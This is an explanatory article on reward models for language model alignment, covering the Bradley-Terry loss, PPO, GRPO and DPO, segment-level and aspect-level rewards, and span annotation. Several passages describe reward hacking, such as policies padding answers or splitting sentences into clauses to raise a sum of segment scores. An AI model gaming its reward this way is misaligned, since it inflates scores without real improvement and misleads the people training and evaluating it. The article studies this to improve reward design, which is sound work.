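# Fine-grained and prior-informed reward models for language model alignment

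## How a reward model turns preferences into a training signal

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score for the answer. Developers use these scores to train another language model, the policy, to produce more of the kinds of answers that score well. The technique developed as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method used to train the first ChatGPT. It is appealing because people can often recognise a clear or tactful answer even when they can't write a formula for one.

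The usual reward model gives a whole answer one score, called a holistic reward. Researchers have tried to make the reward more informative by scoring sentences separately, by scoring qualities such as accuracy and relevance separately, and by building in the designer's prior knowledge. These methods all modify the same basic procedure.

### The standard procedure

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the procedure into three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on example exchanges until it answers questions instead of continuing the text. Next they collect comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two answers to a prompt, and fit a reward model to those choices. Finally, the fine-tuned model, now called the policy, writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the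 policy's weights. OpenAI's InstructGPT set this pattern in 2022. According to Lambert, it used roughly 10,000 examples for the first step, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, explain the use of comparisons instead of absolute marks by pointing to inconsistency between raters. Two experts may give similar answers quite different marks, and a model fitted to those marks has to absorb the noise. Relative judgements suffer less from this problem. Ranking also produces many comparisons at once. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Those pairs overlap heavily, and a reward model overfits if developers shuffle them into the data as though they were independent, so OpenAI averaged the loss over all the pairs from one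 prompt.

The reward model is a language model whose final layer, which predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), has been replaced by a single linear layer. This new layer maps the internal representation at the answer's last token to one number. Developers commonly train the reward model for only one pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

Fitting the scores to the choices requires an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It makes the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the score gap, r(A) − r(B):

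P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The Bradley-Terry loss for one comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice.

Suppose a rater compares two answers to the question "On what date did Apollo 11 land on the Moon, and which astronaut stayed in orbit?" Answer A correctly gives 20 July 1969 and Michael Collins. Answer B gives the right date but names Buzz Aldrin, who walked on the surface, and adds a sentence about the height of the rocket. The rater picks A. Partway through training, the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. The gap is 0.8, the preference probability is 1 / (1 + 0.449) = 0.69, and the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37. If the rater had picked B, the same scores would have given a loss of 1.17. Widening the gap to 3 in A's favour would lower the loss to 0.05. The loss never reaches zero, so training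 can always reduce it a little by pushing the two scores further apart, however similar the answers are.

Adding a constant to both scores does not change the probability or the loss, because the gap stays the same. At 6.2 and 5.4, for example, it is still 0.8. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt without affecting the fit, so scores of 1.2 on one prompt and 0.9 on another do not show which answer is better. Doubling both scores, however, doubles the gap and raises the probability to 0.83. These properties matter because developers train the reward model on pairs and then use it to score answers one at a time, as Xiao and Zhu note.

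### Training against the score

In the last step the policy does not simply maximise the reward. The usual objective is the average, over the policy's own answers, of

r(x, y) − β × [log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy and π_ref a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The bracket, averaged, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, and the whole second term is the KL penalty. If the policy has come to write some answer 148 times as often as the frozen copy would, the bracket is about 5, and with β at 0.05 the answer loses 0.25 of its score. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the penalty as keeping the model close to the training distribution. That is where the reward model has seen examples. Further out, its scores are extrapolation.

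Only the last token receives a reward. Every earlier token receives zero, so the training algorithm has to work out which of them raised or lowered the final score. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) lists this problem, called credit assignment, among the standing difficulties of reinforcement learning with sparse rewards. Common algorithms handle it in different ways.

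Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains an additional network, the value model, to predict at each token how much reward is still to come. The change in that prediction becomes the token's advantage, which measures how much better or worse the token was than expected. Suppose the value model predicts a final score of 1.0 after answer B's correct date and only 0.5 once "Aldrin" appears. That word gets an advantage of −0.5, and training makes it less likely in that position. In practice, PPO usually combines these differences over several tokens. PPO also clips the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities to limit how far a single batch can move the policy.

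Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does not use the value model. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average. If four answers score 1.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.3, the average is 0.7, and answer B, with 0.4, is 0.3 below it. GRPO normally rescales this difference by the spread of the group's scores to get the advantage and then, as Lambert explains, applies the same advantage to every token of the answer. It therefore penalizes the correct date in answer B as much as the wrong name. The penalty on the date averages out only over many samples, in which correct dates also appear in good answers.

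Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model as well. The policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives β × log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels in the score gap between two answers just as an added constant does. Developers can therefore put the policy's own probabilities into the Bradley-Terry loss and train on a fixed set of comparisons, without sampling. This is much simpler to run, but it leaves no standalone scorer for developers to inspect or correct.

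Xiao and Zhu partly defend giving the reward only at the end of an answer. Each token is trained on the reward accumulated from that point to the end, so the signal reaches every position even though the reward is given once. They also show that PPO's one-step advantage has the same form as a shaped reward, which adds intermediate rewards without changing the best policy. And often nobody can judge a sentence fairly before seeing the whole answer. RLHF with holistic rewards does work, but spreading one score over 300 tokens adds no information about which of them was wrong. The value model has to learn that from many other whole-answer scores, while GRPO relies on averaging.

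### What one preference label omits

The label on the Apollo pair records only that the rater preferred A to B, which is at most one bit of information. The rater probably also knew that B's second sentence contains a serious factual error and that the remark about the rocket is merely irrelevant, but the reward model receives none of this. If most of the losing answers in a dataset are both long and wrong, it is impossible to determine from the comparisons alone whether raters rejected them for their length or their errors.

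Training can lose information even when raters supply it. Lambert notes that when annotators grade answers or say how strongly they prefer one, the most common practice is to reduce the result to chosen and rejected. Metz and colleagues, who surveyed 141 papers on human feedback to learning agents, call pairwise comparison a very limited way to give feedback and argue for a wider range, including corrections, demonstrations and comments in ordinary language. They base their argument on what people can express. Experiments need to test separately whether each kind of richer label produces better policies for the same labelling budget.

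### Accuracy and reward hacking

The simplest test of a reward model is its accuracy, which is the share of held-out comparisons in which it scores the rater's preferred answer higher. Random guessing gets 50%. Accuracy ignores the size of the gap, so a pair scored 1.2 and 0.4 counts the same as one scored 0.41 and 0.40. It also measures the reward model on answers collected beforehand, while training moves the policy towards answers that the reward model overrates.

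Training a policy against a reward model can lead to reward hacking, in which the score rises without the improvement it was meant to measure. If a reward model scores longer answers higher because its raters favored them, the policy will learn to pad its answers. A sign of reward hacking is that the training score diverges from a separate measure of quality. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports this pattern in policies trained against a judge, a language model prompted to grade answers. When the judge gave its verdict without reasoning first, its scores kept rising during training while those from a separate gold-standard judge began to fall. Policies trained against reasoning judges did reach high scores from the gold-standard judge.

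Experiments on over-optimization need a second judgment of every answer, and human judgments are expensive. Many researchers therefore follow Gao and colleagues (2023) in using a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. This method cannot reveal a fault that the gold model shares with the reward model being tested.

### Where learned rewards are used in 2026

Some answers can be scored without a learned reward, because a program can compare a mathematical result with the known solution or run code against tests. Training on such checks, known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is a growing part of the work. Lambert describes learned preference rewards as a complement to it, used for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify. Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on about a million preference pairs and then, in a small later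 stage, on about 10,000 checkable prompts. DeepSeek-R1's final stage combined checks for reasoning problems with preference reward models for general requests. The KL penalty has become less common with this shift, and many developers who train on checkable problems turn it off entirely.

Developers use language models as judges when an answer can't be checked automatically but a capable model can assess it. They also train some models specifically for scoring, and call these generative reward models because they write a critique before giving a verdict. Sources disagree on how good they are. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) says they are more accurate and interpretable than reward models that return only a number, while Lambert writes that they tend to score lower on reward-model benchmarks. Both claims are passing remarks in surveys of the field, not results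 of head-to-head tests, and performance may well depend on the judge.

### "Fine-grained", "prior-informed" and the builder's choices

A reward can be fine-grained by segment, by aspect, or both. Scoring by segment gives each stretch of the answer its own score, so answer B would gain something for its first sentence and lose something for its second. This helps directly with credit assignment, because the low score is attached to the faulty segment. Scoring by aspect gives each named quality its own score, so B would do badly on factual accuracy and somewhat better on relevance. This identifies the kind of fault but not its location.

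Prior knowledge is information that the designer adds to the reward beyond the preference labels, such as a rubric (a list of written criteria) or a correction for a known bias towards length. A reward that uses prior knowledge can still be a single number for the whole answer, and a sentence-by-sentence reward can come entirely from labels.

Anyone building a reward model therefore faces a series of decisions, and the early ones limit the later:

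1. What to score: whole answers or segments, and overall quality or separate aspects.
2. Which labels to collect. Raters can compare answers, mark the span that contains an error, grade each aspect or record the strength of a preference. Xiao and Zhu warn that preference data for single segments is difficult to obtain, and suggest having a strong language model grade the answer with and without the segment and taking the difference.
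3. What to build in, given that a wrong assumption goes into the reward as firmly as a right one.
4. How to combine the scores. A weighted sum is the simplest method, and its weights fix how much lost accuracy a gain in relevance can buy back.
5. How to test the result, both on held-out comparisons and on the answers that a policy produces after training against it.

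## Labelling errors by hand and rewarding each segment

The most direct way to find out which part of an answer is wrong is to ask a person to mark it. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, collected such marks, trained a separate reward model for each type of error, and rewarded the policy after every segment instead of once at the end. They tested this by training GPT-2 to produce less toxic text and T5, an older Google model, to answer questions in a short paragraph. The toxicity experiment changes where the reward is given but keeps its total the same. The question-answering experiment changes the labels, the aspects scored and the reward positions all at once, so its results are harder to interpret.

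### What the annotators marked

The question-answering data, released as QA-Feedback, build on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions with human-written answers of about 65 words. Each question comes with Wikipedia passages that contain the relevant information, so a statement counts as "false" if the passages contradict it or do not support it. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned T5-large on 1,000 of the human-written answers and had it answer about 2,850 more training questions and 500 development questions. They then gave one answer per question to a pool of 15 crowdworkers, whom they had picked after reviewing about 70 submissions to a qualification task.

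The workers looked for three types of error, each with its own segment size:

- Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, scored by sub-sentence (a sentence cut at its commas and semicolons).
- Incorrect or unverifiable facts, scored by sentence.
- Missing information, scored once for the whole answer.

Workers checked a stretch of text for factual errors only if they had not already marked it as irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent. They also identified the passage sentences whose content was missing from the answer, and rewrote the answer to fix everything they had marked. About three quarters of the marked spans were relevance errors, and 75% of the answers lacked information that the passages contained.

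The researchers chose the segment sizes after testing how often workers agreed. Two workers independently labelled each of 300 answers. They rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed 83% of the time on whether a sub-sentence had a relevance error, 92% on whether a sentence had a factual error, and 85% on whether an answer was complete. The researchers therefore used the segment containing each error and discarded the exact boundaries. These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement. Two workers who each called 75% of answers incomplete at random would agree 62.5% of the time, so 85% is respectable but less impressive than it looks.

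For comparison, the same workers also gave ordinary preferences. They saw four answers to each question and judged all six pairs, with ties allowed. Either task took about six minutes per question and paid about $1.65, whereas writing a full answer takes about 15 minutes. The claim that fine-grained labels cost no more than preferences is based on this figure and holds per question. In those six minutes, a worker either marked one answer in detail or made six comparisons among four answers. In total, the fine-grained training data contained roughly 15,400 labelled sub-sentences and 5,000 labelled sentences, and the preference training data contained about 15,000 untied comparisons.

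### Three reward models and one formula

Each type of error gets its own reward model, built on Longformer, a small language model that reads long inputs but does not generate text. For relevance, the researchers put a separator before each sub-sentence and trained the model to classify, at that separator, whether the sub-sentence contains an error. A sub-sentence scores +1 if it is clean and −1 if it has an error. The facts model does the same for sentences, with the passages added to its input. Its training skips sentences that workers marked only as irrelevant, because nobody had checked their facts.

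The completeness model gives the whole answer one score and learns from pairs of answers with the Bradley-Terry loss. To make the pairs, the researchers matched each worker's corrected answer and four sampled answers to the passage sentences they drew on. They then ranked the samples by how well their passage sentences overlapped with those of the correction. This produced 6,821 pairs without a person comparing the answers.

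The reward for token t then combines everything:

r_t = Σ_k Σ_j [t = T(k, j)] × w_k × R_k(x, y, j) − β × log(π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t))

The index k runs over the reward models, and j runs over the segments that model k scores. T(k, j) is the position of the last token in segment j, and the square bracket equals 1 when t is that position and 0 otherwise. R_k is the score from model k, w_k is that model's weight, and the last term is the KL penalty, applied at each token. PPO runs on these rewards as before. The weights in the main experiment were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness.

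Take the Apollo question again (on what date did Apollo 11 land, and which astronaut stayed in orbit?) and suppose the policy writes: "Buzz Aldrin stayed in orbit. The rocket stood about 111 metres tall, and the landing took place on 20 July 1969." The first sentence is relevant but false. The second is true, although its first clause is irrelevant. Suppose the completeness model gives the whole answer 0.2. Leaving out the KL penalty, the rewards are:

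| Segment ending here | Relevance × 0.3 | Facts × 0.5 | Completeness × 0.3 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Buzz Aldrin stayed in orbit." | +0.3 | −0.5 | | −0.2 |
| "The rocket stood about 111 metres tall," | −0.3 | | | −0.3 |
| "and the landing took place on 20 July 1969." | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.06 | +0.86 |
| Total | | | | 0.36 |

A holistic reward with the same total would give 0.36 at the last token and zero at every earlier token. The answer containing the false name would get a mildly positive score, with no separate reward to mark the name as an error.

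The benefit of the earlier rewards is less clear than it looks in the table. If the algorithm credits each token with all the reward still to come, "Aldrin" gets 0.36 under either scheme, because everything in the table comes after it. Only later tokens are credited differently. The date, for example, gets 0.86 with segment rewards, because the penalties for earlier errors don't count against it, and 0.36 without them. PPO, however, usually gives distant rewards less weight. A setting called λ multiplies a reward's influence by, say, 0.95 for each token of distance. Suppose that the value model is still untrained and predicts zero everywhere, and that "Aldrin" is 5 tokens before the end of its sentence, 15 before the comma and 30 before the end of the answer. Its advantage under segment rewards is −0.2 × 0.77 − 0.3 × 0.46 + 0.86 × 0.21, or about −0.11. Under the single final reward it is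 0.36 × 0.21, or about +0.08. Training would therefore make the wrong name less likely with segment rewards but more likely with the single final reward.

A perfect value model would remove this difference, because its prediction would drop by the full penalty for the error as soon as "Aldrin" appeared. Segment rewards help to the extent that real value models fail to do this.

### Detoxification: the same total, paid earlier

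The first experiment tests that effect fairly cleanly. GPT-2 large continued prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 100,000 sentence-length web texts that tend to provoke toxic continuations, and wrote at most 48 tokens for each. Perspective, a toxicity classifier trained on millions of human ratings, supplied the reward. It scores text from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic).

Let P_j be Perspective's score for the first j sentences of a continuation, P_0 its score before the first sentence, and n the number of sentences. The holistic reward is 1 − P_n. The sentence-level reward for sentence j is P_(j−1) − P_j, the amount by which that sentence lowers the toxicity of the text so far. Added up over the continuation, the intermediate scores cancel:

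(P_0 − P_1) + (P_1 − P_2) + … + (P_(n−1) − P_n) = P_0 − P_n = (1 − P_n) + (P_0 − 1)

The sentence rewards add up to the holistic reward plus P_0 − 1, a term that does not depend on what the policy writes. If the toxicity scores are 0, 0.05, 0.45 and 0.40, the three sentences earn −0.05, −0.40 and +0.05. Their total is −0.40, which is 1 below the holistic reward of 0.60. Adding a constant does not change which continuation is best, so with equal KL penalties both versions would favour the same policy. Compared with the holistic reward, the sentence rewards add only an earlier signal of where the toxicity came in.

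Wu and colleagues sampled four continuations per test prompt, took the toxicity score of the most toxic one, and averaged these scores over prompts. The average was 0.192 for the original GPT-2, 0.130 after training on the holistic reward, and 0.081 after training on sentence rewards. Toxicity also fell faster during training with sentence rewards. Perplexity measures how poorly a larger model predicts the text, so lower values are a rough guide to fluency. It was 9.58 for the original GPT-2, 11.75 with the holistic reward, and 9.77 with sentence rewards. Sentence rewards require more calls to the classifier, one for every sentence.

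The two runs differed in more than the placement of the reward. The researchers searched the same grid of settings for each and chose settings that gave similar perplexity. The holistic run used a KL coefficient β of 0.3 and λ of 0.99, while the sentence-level run used 0.1 and 0.95. In their search, a larger β went with higher toxicity, so part of the toxicity gap between 0.130 and 0.081 could come from the weaker penalty. But the sentence-level policy also stayed more fluent despite being freer to drift, which is hard to explain by the penalty alone. The experiment is good evidence that placement matters in this setting, though the size of the effect could change at equal β. The experiment also covers only short texts, and the same classifier rewarded and graded the policies.

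### Question answering: what the people preferred

For the second experiment, the researchers trained one T5 policy with the three fine-grained reward models and another with a holistic reward model fitted to the workers' preferences. The same workers then marked errors in the answers to 200 test questions. The fine-grained policy's answers had fewer irrelevant or repetitive sub-sentences and fewer factual errors than the holistic policy's. The holistic policy made considerably fewer factual errors than the starting model, but its answers were more irrelevant and repetitive. On completeness, the workers preferred the fine-grained answer in 19.5% of cases and the holistic one in 9.5%, and called the other 71% ties.

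They also judged overall quality, and the fine-grained policy won 30.5% of comparisons, lost 24.5% and tied 45%. On 200 examples, that is 61 wins and 49 losses. The lead of 6 percentage points has a standard error of about 5.2 points, which gives a 95% interval from roughly −4 to +16. If both policies were equally likely to win each of the 110 decided comparisons, a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time or more. The evidence for a lead in completeness is stronger, with 39 wins to 19 and a 10-point lead whose interval is about 3 to 17. Neither interval includes all of the variation between training runs.

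The test of single error types favours the fine-grained policy, because its reward models learned from the same definitions that the workers used when grading. The holistic policy was trained on overall preference, so it should have done well on that comparison, and there it was not significantly worse than the fine-grained policy. The results can also reasonably be read in the fine-grained policy's favour, since it did no worse on overall preference without ever seeing an overall preference label, and did better on each named error. That is useful to a builder who cares about factual errors in particular, but it doesn't show that people generally like the answers more.

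The automatic scores add little evidence that the fine-grained policy is better. The facts model classified 81.6% of its sentences as free of factual errors, against 78.1% for the holistic policy, and the other two reward models also scored it higher. But the fine-grained policy was trained against these three models, so reward hacking could have raised its scores. Rouge, which measures word overlap with a human-written answer and was not used in training, was 49.93 for the fine-grained policy and 49.84 for the holistic one.

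### Why the fine-grained policy did better

Wu and colleagues suggest that the gains come from a more specific and localised signal. The reward models' accuracy supports the claim about specificity. On held-out pairs, the completeness model picked the more complete answer 70.9% of the time, while the holistic preference model matched the workers' preferences only 57.2% of the time, where chance is 50%. The relevance model classified 69.6% of sub-sentences correctly, and the facts model classified 77.8% of sentences correctly. About 68% of the labelled training sentences had no factual error, so a model that always answered "no error" would score about 68% on a similar sample. Still, the facts model caught more than 80% of the errors that workers had marked in direct answers to the question, which are the errors a user would mind most.

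The gap between 70.9% and 57.2% reflects label consistency as well as any benefit of narrower questions. The completeness pairs came from a fixed matching rule, which is more consistent than a person, while the preference pairs came from people weighing several faults at once. Separating the two explanations would require human comparisons on completeness alone. The 57.2% figure also means that the holistic policy was trained against a weak reward model. This may fairly represent what six minutes of comparisons can achieve on this task, but it's a poor guide to how the fine-grained method would compare with a strong preference model.

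The question-answering experiment does not show whether localising the rewards helped, because the fine-grained policy differed from the holistic one in its labels and its separate aspects as well as in having rewards spread through the answer. The experiment lacks a third policy that gets the same three sets of scores with the same weights, but receives their sum at the last token, like the 0.36 in the Apollo example. If that policy matched the fine-grained one, the gain would come from the labels and the aspects. Anyone repeating this work should run this comparison first, because it needs no new annotation and shows whether segment rewards are worth the added complexity.

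### Weights, ablations and length

The weights give a developer some control over the policy's style. The researchers trained policies with the relevance weight at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, keeping the other two weights at 0.5 and 0.3. Separately, they removed one reward model at a time. In the table below, the relevance and facts columns give the share of segments in which the reward model found no errors, and the completeness column gives the average score.

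| Setting | Data | Relevance | Facts | Completeness | Rouge | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance weight 0.4 | test | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 48.99 | 75 |
| Relevance weight 0.3 | test | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 49.93 | 99 |
| Relevance weight 0.2 | test | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 48.72 | 110 |
| All three models | development | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 44.29 | 102 |
| Without relevance | development | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 38.52 | 179 |
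| Without facts | development | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 43.18 | 78 |
| Without completeness | development | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 43.61 | 94 |

The relevance and completeness rewards conflict. Without the relevance model, the policy copied long stretches of the passages and repeated itself, and Rouge fell by almost six points. Without the facts model, it tended to answer directly and ignore the passages. When asked how much it cost to raise the wreck of the cruise ship Costa Concordia, it answered $2 billion, which according to the passages was the cost of the whole disaster, including compensation and scrapping. Removing either the facts or the completeness model changed Rouge by only about a point, so the evidence that removing them does harm comes mostly from the reward models' own scores and from reading examples.

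The formula also rewards length, because it adds up segment scores without dividing by the number of segments. Each relevant, true sentence with no commas adds 0.8. A policy could also use punctuation to split one relevant sentence into three clauses, which would raise its relevance reward from 0.3 to 0.9. An irrelevant but true sentence of one clause adds −0.3 + 0.5 = +0.2, so accurate padding increases the total reward. Lowering the relevance weight to 0.2 raises that sentence's reward to 0.3, and the answers in the table do get longer as the weight falls.

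The policy could earn more reward by adding sentences. An extra one-clause sentence whose chances of being free of relevance and factual errors matched the full system's averages (0.516 and 0.825) would earn about 0.33. Yet average length on the development set rose only 5%, from 97 for the starting model to 102, probably because of the KL penalty and a cap of 200 tokens. Longer or less constrained training might increase length more. The toxicity reward doesn't create this incentive, because its total depends only on the finished text, not on the number of sentences. Other rewards can be given the same structure by scoring each segment on the change it makes to a running score. Averaging or reweighting the scores are other remedies.

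Both policies were also small by current standards, since GPT-2 large and T5-large each have fewer than a billion parameters. The T5 policy was also given passages known to contain the answer. Stronger models make fewer obvious mistakes, so their errors are harder for annotators to find and for a small classifier to detect. Whether the 2023 results carry over to stronger models depends first on who can mark those models' errors.

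### Human and model annotators since 2025

CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, used human marks again, with a newer policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Four annotators read pairs of long answers based on restaurant reviews, news, Wikipedia pages and research papers. They highlighted what they liked and disliked, ticked reasons from a list, and then chose the better answer. The full task took 455 seconds per pair, against 419 for choosing alone, so the marks added 9% to the time. This is a tighter comparison than the six-minute figure in the 2023 study, because the annotators read the same two answers in both cases. It suggests that careful reading takes most of the time.

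The researchers used the marks to build preference pairs rather than segment rewards. They had the model rewrite each disliked span in turn, from left to right, and trained it to prefer each version to the one before. Human judges compared responses to 40 held-out prompts, and their choices gave the policy trained on rewrites an Elo rating (a scale of relative strength borrowed from chess) of 1634, against 1465 for one trained on the annotators' plain choices. A gap of 169 corresponds to winning about 73% of the time, though the 95% interval for the gap runs from 4 to 247. The rewrite policy trained on 1,303 pairs and the plain-choice policy on 277, but the number of pairs explains little of the gain, because training the rewrite policy on a sample of 277 pairs still gave a rating of 1620.

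Part of the benefit may come from the rewriting itself, which creates better answers than the model produced unaided. A policy trained only on each answer's original and final versions scored 1612, which was not statistically distinguishable from the step-by-step result. The study therefore supports marking spans more strongly than it supports training on them one at a time. Because the edits were small, training on the step-by-step pairs with standard DPO could make the model degenerate badly, so the researchers used a related loss meant for pairs that differ only slightly.

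The weak point of span labels is low agreement between annotators. CH-Wang and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance, and found 0.47 for the choice between answers but almost no agreement on exact spans. They argue that annotators left out spans more than they disagreed about them, because nobody had asked them to mark every fault and one person might well endorse another's mark. This explanation is plausible for likes and dislikes, but less reassuring when the marks are supposed to be errors. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) compared two people's error marks on summaries and found an F1 score (which combines the share of each person's marks that match the other's) between 0.28 and 0.34 when any overlap counted as a match. Requiring the same error type as well lowered the score to between 0.11 and 0.20. The 2023 study avoided much of this problem by converting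 spans to whole sentences and clauses, but lost some precision.

Language models can now mark error spans, but researchers disagree about how well they do it. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) tested models on three annotation tasks and found moderate agreement with people overall. In some cases, agreement was as high as among crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test. *Real-World Summarization* concluded that models were not yet fully trustworthy for its task. One reason for doubt was that they marked more errors when the prompt asked them to be more lenient and included an example of a correct highlight. *Text2Grad* (2025) used GPT-4o to mark spans for training a reward model and reported 82–94% agreement with people, with fewer than 3% of annotations incorrect.

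The high and low figures are not directly comparable. People who judge whether a model's marks are reasonable can approve marks they would not have made themselves, and errors the model missed don't count against it. When people mark the answers independently, both count as disagreements. Anyone using a model as annotator should therefore have people mark a sample without seeing the model's marks, and measure agreement on the segments that will receive rewards. *Text2Grad* checks that each marked span appears word for word in the answer, and removes or relabels those that don't. This simple safeguard catches invented quotations but not true statements marked as false.

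### Segment rewards against hallucination

Most recent work applies these ideas to hallucination, where a model states something false or unsupported. Segment rewards suit this problem because a long answer may be wrong in a single name. *BALTO* (2026) converts judgements on individual factual claims into signals for individual tokens. Its theoretical analysis finds that a single score for the whole answer misassigns credit when an error is local. It adds that detailed feedback alone does not determine how to credit the tokens, and balances the signals so that training moves probability from hallucinated to faithful content. The 2023 formula shows why this second step matters, since its labels were sound but the way it added them up still favoured padding.

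*FARCA* (2026) tests more directly how finely to assign credit. It compares its method with FaithRL, which also uses factual supervision but updates each reasoning step as a unit. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the finer method scored an average of 1.75 percentage points higher over four hallucination benchmarks, including gains of 2.09 on TruthfulQA and 2.67 on HalluQA. The improvement is modest, and FaithRL already scores parts of an answer, so the result is little evidence about the larger move away from holistic rewards. *FARCA* also weights its credit by how reliable the factual check is, which may account for some of the gain.

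*Features as Rewards* (2026) computes rewards from a model's internal activations. With Gemma-3-12B as the policy, the method locates names and other entities that may be hallucinated, has the policy act on each one, and scores the result using the activations of a frozen copy of the original model. Using a frozen copy should make the reward harder to game, because the policy cannot raise its score merely by changing its own activations, though it can still learn to write text that misleads the copy.

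All three methods need a detector that can find the error, and training a good one is difficult. The usual span-level reward for a detector is the F1 overlap between the spans it marks and the correct ones. *SOPO* (2026) argues that this single score is too coarse because it combines how well the detector places boundaries, covers the whole error and tells true from false. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) instead drops the span reward and rewards the detector only for deciding correctly whether an answer contains a hallucination. It does this because a small model generates the hallucinated training answers, and small models often mislabel which span they made up.

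## Inferring segment and token rewards from whole-answer preferences

Most existing preference data records only which of two whole answers a rater preferred, so marking errors by hand would require new annotation. Several methods try to infer segment or token rewards from these comparisons instead. Some train a reward model to score each part of an answer. Others divide the score of an ordinary holistic reward model among the parts.

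### Many splits fit the same comparison

When a reward model adds up its segment scores and puts the totals into the Bradley-Terry loss, the loss doesn't depend on how each total is split among the segments. For example, if the winning answer's two segments score 0.9 and 0.1 and the losing answer totals 0.3, the gap is 0.7 and the loss is 0.40. The loss is the same if the winning segments score 0.1 and 0.9, or 5 and −4. The training signal doesn't depend on the split either, because the loss has the same slope with respect to every segment score in an answer.

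The network learns to score segments differently only because it has to score many thousands of answers. If correct landing dates for Apollo 11 appear in both winning and losing answers, but "Buzz Aldrin stayed in orbit" appears only in losing ones, the network fits the data best by giving that claim a low score wherever it appears. The network can't separate the effects of two faults that always occur together, such as excessive length and factual error.

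The segmentation and the model's architecture also affect how the reward is divided among segments. A segment that contains both the date and the name can receive only one score. A reward model that processes text from left to right can base the last segment's score on the whole answer, so it can give every earlier segment zero and put the entire reward on the last one. This is a holistic reward, and it still fits the comparisons well. High accuracy on held-out pairs is therefore no evidence that the segment scores are right.

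### Cutting answers by entropy

*Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scores short phrases. It finds them by running a fine-tuned language model over each answer and computing the entropy of the model's prediction for each token, which measures how uncertain the model is about that token. A token starts a new segment if its entropy exceeds a cutoff. The idea is that the start of a phrase is hard to predict and the rest follows from it. In "Michael Collins stayed in orbit", the model may be unsure about "Michael" but should then be almost certain of "Collins", so the name stays in one segment.

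The entropy cutoff was 1.75 for the Phi models and 2.0 for Llama-3-8B. If the entropy uses natural logarithms, 1.75 equals the entropy of a choice among about six equally likely tokens. Cutoffs between 1.75 and 2.25 produced segments averaging 10 to 22 tokens. A cutoff of 1.5 produced shorter segments and a weaker policy.

The reward model then scores each segment, and the average of these scores goes into the Bradley-Terry loss. Yin and colleagues chose the average after looking through their data, where the winning answers seemed better on average, and they warn that other datasets may need a different rule. Averaging assumes that raters give every segment equal weight. One dangerous segment out of twenty then counts for only a twentieth of the total, so the minimum score might suit a safety dataset better.

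### Training on an average and maximising a sum

PPO maximises the sum of the segment rewards, whereas the loss uses their average. An answer with four segments scored 0.6 has a lower average than one with two segments scored 1.0, but a higher sum (2.4 versus 2.0). Adding a constant to every segment score doesn't change the loss, as with whole-answer scores, but it does change the sum. A constant of 0.5 adds 0.5 for each segment, which gives longer answers a bonus.

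Yin and colleagues deal with this by normalising each reward according to its position. They give segment t of T the relative position p = t/T, sample 60,000 items from the preference data, and fit two lines to the rewards found at each position:

Mean(p) = w_μ × log p + b_μ

Std(p) = w_σ × log p + b_σ

Each segment reward then becomes (r − Mean(p)) / Std(p). If the mean and standard deviation were both 0.5 everywhere, the two segments scored 1.0 would total 2.0 and the four scored 0.6 would total 0.8, so the totals would again rank in the same order as the averages. Position matters because answers often open with a greeting or similar phrase, which tends to score low. Subtracting one overall mean would penalise these openings and, as Yin and colleagues put it, produce an "impolite LM".

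Normalisation doesn't completely remove the incentive for length, because a segment that is better than usual for its position still adds to the sum. In the same example, ten segments scored 0.8 would total 6.0 after normalisation, far more than the two segments scored 1.0.

Finally, they divide each segment's reward evenly among its tokens, so a 12-token segment with a reward of 0.6 gives each token 0.05. PPO then runs as usual.

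### Results against holistic and token rewards

The main experiment used Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. The researchers trained the reward models on a public collection of about 700,000 comparisons and the policies on prompts from UltraFeedback. They tested the policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge compares answers to 805 instructions with reference answers, and on Arena-Hard, which has 500 harder prompts. Judges tend to favour longer answers, so AlpacaEval also has a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for this bias.

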